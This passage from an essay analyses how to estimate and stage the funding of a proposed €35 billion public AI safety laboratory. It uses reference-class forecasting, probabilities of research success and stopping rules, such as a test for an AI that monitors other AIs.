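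A more useful estimate gives the amount that would be enough with a given probability. In the IT study published in 2022, about 11 per cent of projects cost more than twice their budgets, and the tail exponent was about 1.3. On those figures, a funder who wanted to be 95 per cent sure of finishing a €35 billion laboratory would need about 3.6 times the budget, or €125 billion. No government is likely to reserve that much, so the funder would have to accept a real chance of abandoning the project. Applying the IT study to such a laboratory is, however, a very long extrapolation.

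### Which class fits an AI laboratory

The argument for classing the project with solar projects is that most of the money would buy standard equipment. Chips, connections and buildings make up €24.5 billion of the €31.5 billion, or 78 per cent. A data centre contains thousands of nearly identical racks, so its builders can learn by repetition, as solar builders do. The companies have quickly built larger and larger sites, which suggests that their builders have learned this way. Juijn and colleagues point out that the laboratory could also rent its computers to companies and universities if the research failed.

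The case for putting the laboratory in the IT class is that its purpose is to produce new software, and data centres built cheaply and on time are little use if that software never passes its tests. The software's requirements may change whenever a test reveals a new danger. Many parts of an AI system also depend on one another, so a mistake in one can mean changes to the rest.

One compromise is to apply a different class to each part. If the equipment accounts for 78 per cent of €35 billion and overruns as much as solar power projects do, and everything else overruns as much as IT projects do, the expected total is about €42 billion. This seems a better estimate for the laboratory than either extreme, but it is probably too low. Researchers who need two more years also need two more years of computing, so a software problem would also raise costs in the equipment budget, which looks safe.

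Estimates based on the IT class may also be too optimistic. The organisations in that data mostly wanted systems that somebody already knew how to build, such as payroll or ordering. The closest precedents for an AI with a new kind of safety guarantee are programmes like Cyc and the Human Brain Project, which kept fairly close to their planned costs but did not reach their goals.

### The price of an unsolved problem

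Each of these methods needs information or experience that nobody has for an unsolved research problem. A bottom-up estimate needs a list of parts, and nobody can list the parts of something that has not been invented. Extrapolating a trend requires a quantity that researchers have measured for years, and reference class forecasting requires finished projects of the same kind. Experts can always give an opinion, but they have had no chance to learn from solving the same problem before.

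The €31.5 billion is therefore the price of running a laboratory for three years, whether or not it produces trustworthy AI. Juijn and colleagues acknowledge that any sufficiently ambitious approach might fail, but they do not include that risk in the cost.

The risk greatly affects the expected cost. Suppose the laboratory spends €10.5 billion a year and has the same chance of solving the problem each year. If that chance is 20 per cent, it will need on average five years and €52.5 billion. If the chance is 5 per cent, the averages rise to twenty years and €210 billion, and if the approach cannot work, no amount of money will be enough.

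A funder could not quickly tell from the laboratory's failures whether its yearly chance of success was 20 per cent or 5 per cent. It would still have nothing after three years about half the time if the chance was 20 per cent, and 86 per cent of the time if it was 5 per cent. A funder who began by thinking the two equally likely would be only 63 per cent confident in the lower figure after three years without success and €31.5 billion in spending.

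Trying several approaches helps if they are really different. If each has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 27 per cent with three independent approaches and 65 per cent with ten. The gain is smaller if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, or if dividing the money leaves each team with too little.

### Paying in stages

A funder cannot calculate what a solution will cost, but it can limit how much it spends before finding out that an approach is wrong. To do this it needs a stopping rule, which sets in advance the result required for the next payment, the deadline, and who will judge the result. For example, an AI that monitors other AIs might have to catch 95 per cent of harmful actions in a secret test while blocking fewer than one harmless action in a thousand. The developers could have 18 months to meet this standard, and an outside team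 could run the test.

The €35 billion might then consist of €500 million for small experiments, €3 billion for a working prototype and €31.5 billion for the full laboratory. If 40 per cent of such projects pass the first test and half of those pass the second, the average spending is

€0.5 billion + 0.4 × €3 billion + 0.2 × €31.5 billion = €8 billion

These probabilities are guesses, but the funder can limit the loss without them. If the first test fails, the funder loses €500 million, whatever the chance of failure was.

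A stopping rule should also cover events outside the project. ARIA's decision to cancel its £18 million award depended on a chance conversation. A written rule could require a review whenever commercial models gained an ability the project planned to build.

Tests can also reject good designs. If each test wrongly rejects one in five, two tests in a row will reject 36 per cent. Neural networks might well have failed a strict test in the 1980s, when Strategic Computing mostly passed them over. It is therefore better to test the assumption a design depends on than the performance of an early version. For Guaranteed Safe AI, that could mean checking whether a team's world model predicts the results of experiments not used to build it, long before there is a powerful AI to contain.

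Juijn and colleagues make a serious argument against starting small. They think AI is close to a winner-takes-most market, in which an underfunded laboratory produces inferior models that hardly anyone uses. They also expect leading researchers to stay away unless they are sure of having enough computing power. On this view, a small first payment meant to test whether the project would fail could make it fail.

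The objection applies mainly to a laboratory that competes with commercial models. A funder could meet part of it by guaranteeing salaries for several years and delaying most chip purchases until after the tests, when newer chips would do more for the same money. Staff account for €4.5 billion, about one-seventh of the proposed budget. The researchers could rent computing power before the chips are bought. Juijn and colleagues reject renting from foreign companies because it creates dependence and security risks, but those risks are much smaller for early experiments than for a finished system that a government relies on.
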